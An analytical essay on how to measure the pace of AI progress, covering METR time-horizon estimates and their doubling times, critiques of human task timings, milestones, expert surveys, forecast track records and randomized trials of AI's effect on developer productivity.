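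For an invented model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. This model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

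People often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Adding up short tasks doesn't make a long one. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

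To measure the rate of progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than any single horizon because errors common to all the models cancel out.

### From seven months to 3.6

The doubling time has come down a lot since then, depending on which models one includes:

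| Estimate | Models or period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 only | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2025 only | about 3 months | 16-fold |
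| Kinniment and colleagues | update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The two figures for 2024 differ by six weeks, which is not surprising because Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025 combined. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

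In January 2026, METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks, including more long ones. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models on this suite. The results generally fell within the earlier intervals, but the trend through recent models was steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. It guessed that the pace would return to the old rate in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

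The seven-month figure is an average that goes back to GPT-2, and much of the change had already appeared in models from 2024 and 2025. Estimates for models from 2025 onwards have stayed between three and four and a half months, so it would be wrong to conclude that the pace doubled between March 2025 and November 2026.

The most dramatic recent results were also open to some doubt. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 jumped well above the trend at 50% success but was roughly on trend at 80%. The two trends had previously moved together, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days. We would expect a general improvement to appear in both, so part of the jump may have been noise.

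Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

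METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Much of the difference in length between a short task and a slightly longer one may therefore have little to do with how hard the work is.

The best models crossed most of the flat region between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a time horizon of 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 reached 40 minutes. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, that tenfold increase took less improvement than it seems, and the doublings since then took more. The chart would then understate how much faster models have improved recently. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

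### How the task suite wore out

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually completes and enough that it usually fails. By February 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed, so its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. METR therefore couldn't tell from the estimate whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of the trend or behind it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20.

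When an ordinary benchmark such as MMLU becomes too easy, scores bunch together below the ceiling and progress seems to stop. On METR's suite, the estimates instead kept rising but became much less certain, which made it easy to mistake noise for acceleration.

METR released the enlarged suite at the end of January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

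The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many attempts would also fail, since only 286 of 558 succeeded on the original suite's longer tasks. At that rate METR would need about six attempts to time three successes, which could cost $48,000 for one task. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for this, since they might have to quit their jobs.

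METR has therefore relied more on estimates. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the human time for 21 of 169 tasks, or 12%. Nguyen and Fithian report that in the larger suite, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Cotra notes that estimates are more common among the long tasks. This makes the human times least certain for the tasks that determine the newest models' horizons.

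### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues added new tasks in the update they published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some of these would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Time horizons are still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

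The longer tasks let METR measure current models again, but the times humans would take to complete them are estimates. If the estimators overestimate the times for the longest tasks by more than those for the shorter ones, progress will look faster than it is.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which found the doubling time robust, also measured how much the human times affect the horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's usual method ignores failed attempts, so tasks that many people fail look shorter than they should. The one bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test for would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

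The other part of the update tested judgement. In one task, which is close to METR's own work, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the evaluations and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't check the answers to either task, and choosing a research direction requires the same kind of judgement.

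The models have improved at designing evaluations, though. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness. Two ratings a year apart show the direction of progress but are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

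Models may be improving on judgement-heavy work about as fast as on programming, but from a lower starting point. They may also be improving more slowly on it, in which case the 3.6-month figure describes programming and similar work but not research as a whole. Distinguishing these possibilities would take repeated measurements on the same open-ended tasks over several generations of models.

### The critics and METR's replies

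Witkin argues that the METR graph is beyond repair, mostly because of how METR timed people. METR had only about three successful timings per task, from engineers its staff found mainly through their own professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most people could expect to earn more by taking longer.

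METR agrees that its times are probably too long, but for a different reason, which is that the people it hires don't know the projects. When it tested this on problems from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. Witkin concludes that a "five-hour" task might take a suitable expert one hour. METR replies that readers should think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. That definition is reasonable, and in the same experiment the models' success matched what the contractors' times predicted. But a company that wants to replace an experienced employee needs a comparison with people who already know the project.

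A constant error of this size would set the curve back by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months at the current rate, without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues say in the original paper that their forecast would hold even with a tenfold error.

Witkin's best objection is that the errors probably aren't constant. An expert can't save much time on a task that takes a minute, but might save a lot on one that takes a day. Suppose METR's times are twice an expert's for one-hour tasks and eight times an expert's for 16-hour tasks. If the measured horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours, the horizon in expert time rises only from half an hour to two hours. That is two doublings instead of four, so the true doubling time would be twice as long as the measured one.

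When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. SWE-bench's times were estimates for an engineer who already knew the code, and on the easiest tasks they were shorter than the times contractors actually took. Kwa and colleagues think this made progress look faster. The error affected short tasks more, which is the opposite of what Witkin suspects, but it shows that uneven timing errors can change the doubling time a lot. It is still unclear whether METR's own suite has such a problem. A good test, suggested by a commenter on Witkin's article, would be to turn the criticism into predictions about what a different sample of engineers, with different incentives, would do.

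Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. In its original tasks, models didn't have to work with others, were rarely penalized for a single mistake, and mostly worked in environments that didn't change on their own. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, which Witkin thinks should have been the main finding. But success rates rose at a similar pace on both halves, with no sign of a plateau. Witkin's objection is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary job, but a weaker reason to doubt the pace of improvement.

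Newer data from inside the companies could change that. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google for their employees' real work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index instead of using METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict, which is more relevant to the pace of progress than the size of the gap. Four months at one company isn't much data, but evidence of this kind could show that progress on real work is slower than progress on METR's tasks.

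## Milestones and researchers' judgements of their own field

Much of what people want to know about AI has no benchmark. For those questions, they use two older ways of judging progress: waiting for a notable event or asking researchers how far their field has come.

### What a milestone leaves out

A milestone is a single event that either has happened or hasn't, such as an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Anyone can understand a milestone, and recording one doesn't require a scale or a fitted curve. But a milestone shows only the date on which ability reached one particular level.

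In August 2026, Cotra scored ten milestone forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Several of them show why it is hard to measure the speed of progress from milestones. At the 2025 Olympiad, AI systems won gold, but none solved the sixth and hardest problem. A year later, several got perfect scores. To calculate the speed of progress between those two results, we would also need to know how much harder the sixth problem is than the other five.

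A milestone also doesn't measure progress beyond it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours. Someone waiting for an AI to finish a Pokémon game would have recorded the first result and ignored the second, which was far more impressive.

Developers can also reach a milestone by an unexpected route. Many people once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue did it in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess. Cotra tried to rule out such shortcuts by adding conditions. For the card game Slay the Spire 2, the model had to match a top player with 50 hours of practice, without special training or software built for the game. One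 project's agents won six of ten runs at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a harder one, but they seem to have used software made for the game.

Each condition added to a milestone gives people something else to argue about once the event is near. Cotra had estimated about a 20% chance that an AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs. Cotra was ready to call the forecast beaten, but several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The outcome was judged ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit".

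Sometimes a milestone is removed after people have made forecasts about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which participants predicted whether OpenAI would, in 2025, raise its own rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people. OpenAI dropped that risk category in April, so nobody could score the answers.

### Solved problems and understanding

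Famous open problems in mathematics should avoid most of these difficulties, because mathematicians fixed the wording long ago and a proof is either right or wrong. But in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using these problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that they published the declaration about a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems.

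The medallists write that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they object that solving problems was always a proxy for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, it was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work, so a solution no longer comes with the understanding that used to make it informative.

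In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding have changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen argues that it may take many people to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human work.

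Nguyen may well be right that the understanding will come, but if it comes years after the solution, a count of solved problems is still an inaccurate measure of the pace. Solutions could arrive ten times as fast while understanding grows no faster than before, because only so many mathematicians are available to interpret them. A solved problem is still good evidence of what AI can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast mathematics is advancing.

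### Hanson's question

The other approach is to ask researchers. Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, began doing this in 2012, mostly by talking to people at conferences. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked experts how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level ability, and whether they had noticed any acceleration. He asked them to judge the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise have picked out the parts that had done well.

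About 15 people had answered by 2017, and most said 5 to 10%. The extremes were far apart. An expert on explanations that people can understand said less than 0.5%, an expert on language said 20%, and two people said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of rules, as in timetabling) had already passed human level twenty years before. Nine answers included a view on the pace:

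| Year | Subfield | Distance covered in twenty years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Probability methods | 5–10% | steady |
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | steady |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | steady |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | slower |
| 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | faster |
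| 2016 | Language | 10% | faster |
| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | faster |

In this survey, four people out of nine reported acceleration, although people often cite it as showing that experts saw none. The research project AI Impacts is partly responsible, because its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* opens by saying that only one person observed any, while the table on the same page lists four. AI Impacts probably wrote the opening before the later answers came in. The dates of the answers matter more than the total. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012, but three of the four people who commented on the pace in 2015 and 2016 did, and all three said it had begun within the last five years. This was roughly when deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, became the dominant approach in the field. The sample is tiny and mixes subfields, but the later answers may reflect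 the start of a real change.

### Two ways to extrapolate

Hanson concluded in 2012 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. The calculation assumes constant speed, so a field that has covered a fraction f of the distance in twenty years needs another 20 × (1 − f)/f years. That is 180 years if f is 10% and 380 years if f is 5%.

But AI ability might grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Suppose it rises tenfold every twenty years and has just gone from 1% of human level to 10%. The next tenfold rise would bring it to human level in only twenty more years. In general, the remaining time is 20 × log₁₀(1/f) years, where f is now the share of human level already reached.

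| Share so far | Years left at constant speed | Years left with tenfold growth every twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 26 |
| 10% | 180 | 20 |
| 20% | 80 | 14 |

The answers Hanson collected fit either column. A researcher who has watched a field improve by the same percentage every year might well call the pace steady, even though each year's gain was larger than the last. The problem of unequal steps is worse here, because "5% of the way" needs a scale with a fixed start and finish as well as equal steps. Hanson's experts had to invent that scale on the spot, and there is no reason to think they all used the same one.

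### Asking for a date

Researchers who had to name a date gave much earlier dates. The median estimate in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts then began a series of much larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. It defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the median respondent gave this a 50% chance within 40 years.

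The 2016 respondents were also more optimistic about the recent pace. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 65% thought progress had been faster in the second half of their career than in the first. Another 24% saw no difference, and 11% thought progress had slowed.

These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job within a few years. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the phrasing.

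The estimates also changed considerably in a single year. The 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the one made in 2022, and the estimate for all occupations was 48 years earlier. ChatGPT had appeared during that year. The organisers had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, so the change in who answered might account for some of the shift.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part. To reduce this bias, the organisers kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid respondents. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, still describes the forecasts as "rough estimates" in an FAQ on the survey's methods.

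### Why the two kinds of answer disagree

In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) tried to explain how researchers could expect human-level AI in thirty or forty years if their subfields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance in the previous twenty, with little acceleration.

Some of Grace's explanations concern Hanson's sample. He might have met people from slow subfields, or people who are hard to impress. He asked in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own view, so he might have influenced them. Different kinds of people may also be willing to answer each question.

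Other explanations concern the questions. People badly underestimate how long their own projects will take, and do better if they look at how long similar work took before. Asking about past progress invites that comparison, whereas asking for a date invites the less accurate kind of estimate. One or both questions might be so hard that the answers are meaningless. People might also use a different scale for each part of Hanson's question, and might not count steady exponential growth as acceleration.

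The last group of explanations would make both answers correct. A few fast subfields might be enough to produce human-level AI while most others progress slowly. Or researchers might have good reasons to expect an acceleration that past progress doesn't show yet.

The 2016 survey allowed a partial test, because it included a version of Hanson's question. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated 107 of these answers at constant speed and got a median date of 2056, the same year as the median answer to the direct question. If asking for a date generally made people overoptimistic, we would expect the direct question to give an earlier year. The match could be a coincidence, since the extrapolated dates varied very widely, and a few were more than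 a thousand years away.

The same method applied to Hanson's answers gives the year 2392, so most of the disagreement seems to come from who answered. Hanson talked to people with at least twenty years in a field. When AI Impacts split its own respondents by experience, the differences were large:

| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
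| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

AI Impacts suggests that newcomers may overrate recent work, or that most of the progress really was recent. The second possibility alone is enough to produce a gap of this kind. Suppose again that ability grows tenfold every twenty years and is now at 10% of human level, so it will reach human level in twenty years. A researcher who started twenty years ago has seen it rise from 1%, and extrapolating at a constant speed gives another 200 years. A colleague who started five years ago has seen it rise from 5.6%, and the same method gives 103 years. Both remember the past perfectly and both are much too pessimistic, but the veteran is further off because the slow early years lower the average speed.

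Experience could therefore have made people worse at this particular task. The newcomers' short careers happened to cover a period more like what came next, so they didn't necessarily know better.

Grace's point about a few fast subfields also seems right in hindsight. Respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, and those who named a narrower subfield implied 44 years. Since then, general models trained on text have taken over much of the work of formerly separate subfields, including translation and question answering. An average over all the subfields of 2012 would not have captured this change.

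### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check the surveys' dates for human-level AI, but researchers also forecast narrower milestones, and mathematics gives the clearest result. AI Impacts ran another survey in late 2024 and described it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

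Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, despite being more bullish than most. One reason was that Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters who followed benchmarks closely did much better over shorter periods. Epoch AI scored the survey for 2025, in which 421 people had forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year:

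| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
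| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people were far from typical. Most had come through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were far off on both measures of real-world effects, too high on one and too low on the other. The revenue baseline was already out of date when they saw it, but correcting it would explain only a small part of the error in their revenue forecasts.

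People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on forecasts of next year's benchmarks as people who expected it later. Accuracy on these short-term forecasts is therefore weak evidence about whose view of the next decade is right.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

Todd's October 2026 review covers the previous 18 months and a wider range of forecasters. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

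Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models already scored 53% at the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July.

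Todd gives two reasons for these errors. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often aimed for somewhere between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd read low scores on the wrong scale, treating a rise from 2% to 4% like a later rise from 10% to 12%. On the logistic scale used for capability indexes, the first rise is worth 0.71 units and the second only 0.20. A rise from 10% to 20% is worth 0.81, so doubling a low score is a much bigger step than it looks.

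A forecaster who underestimates the trend will underestimate progress on nearly every question that depends on it, so ten misses may reflect a single mistake. Almost everyone underestimated progress over these eighteen months, which is strong evidence that it surprised people but weaker evidence that they have a permanent bias. Someone who doubles every forecast from now on might overshoot.

Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also have been too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little visible effect on employment or GDP by this point.

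The best-documented case of overestimating the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about two years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. By July they had raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% of the scenario's.

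The exact percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. The chart of time horizons published with the scenario contained an error, which made it unclear what had been predicted. Real progress was at 66% of the pace on the published curve but 104% of the pace on the curve the authors had intended.

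### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

A careful forecast can go out of date quickly, as Cotra's did. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Cotra had placed third among 421 forecasters for 2025, and had already raised this estimate in case the recent, faster trend continued.

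In February, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The measurement was very imprecise and still below the forecast, but ten months remained, and the model had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. In early March, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. By November, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, well beyond the original forecast.

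The ten milestones that Cotra scored in August give a less dramatic picture. Cotra had given five of them an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and five harder versions a 20% chance, which implied that about five of the ten would happen by then. By mid-August, two clearly had (the Pokémon game and the Olympiad), and a third, a simple visual novel, probably had. The mathematics paper and the child's birthday party were ambiguous. The two AI models that Cotra consulted gave conflicting answers on whether an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it. No AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

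Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected. The tally alone can't support such a precise figure. If the five expected events had been spread evenly over the year, about three would have happened by mid-August, and the actual count was between two and five. The strongest sign of speed was that progress in mathematics was far ahead of the forecast. Cotra also pointed out that the milestones had to be easy to specify, which probably made them easier for AI than most real work.

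### Expectations inside the companies

People who work at AI companies now expect much more of AI than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think that by then AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they do now, compared with 5% of American workers.

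Todd's record gives some reason to take the staff's forecasts seriously, since company leaders forecast more accurately than the public did. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and no one can score the staff's forecasts until 2030.

The acceleration of AI progress has surprised even people who expected very fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI's speed-up of the company's research was about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* called this "very unexpected". Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The group had expected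 benchmark scores to rise faster than they did in 2025, and AI's effect on research to grow more slowly than it did in 2026. Their new dates depend heavily on METR's estimate of the speed-up, which is so uncertain that a true value of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

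## How much faster people feel with AI, and how much faster they are

Asking people is the easiest way to find out how much AI speeds them up, but their answers can be wrong. In early 2025, METR both asked and timed a group of programmers. The programmers believed that AI had made them faster, but the timings showed that it had made them slower.

### A trial with early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

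Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and a task took two hours on average.

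The last column shows what each figure would mean for a job that takes an hour without AI:

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | A 60-minute job |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 48 minutes |
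| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The trial was small, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, but even the low end is far from a 20% reduction in time. The raw difference was 34%. The 19% estimate corrects for the fact that the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Experience doesn't easily correct this mistake, because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

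Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Some said working with AI took less effort. This might be why it felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

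Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their own code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. There was little sign that inexperience with Cursor caused the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but that group slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. This doesn't rule out gains from longer practice.

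The trial also shows that the choice of measure matters. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Since the tasks took 19% longer, they wrote roughly a quarter more lines per hour actually worked. A study that counted lines would probably have reported that AI made these developers more productive. Becker and colleagues avoided this by defining the tasks before the coin flip and measuring the time to finish them.

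These results apply to experts working on code they know well, with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues say that even then, AI may well have saved a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. AI models can now complete far longer tasks, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but developers may still misjudge their own speed.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

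METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and warned readers not to rely on them.

AI seemed to cut the time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would have shown the biggest savings were the most likely to be missing.

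More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they were withholding some tasks from the study for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

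Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%. Randomly assigning the remaining jobs doesn't correct this, because the developer has already left out the jobs where AI helps most.

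METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers didn't finish the jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Timing also became difficult, because a developer who starts an AI agent on one job and works on another while it runs has no obvious way to say how long the first job took.

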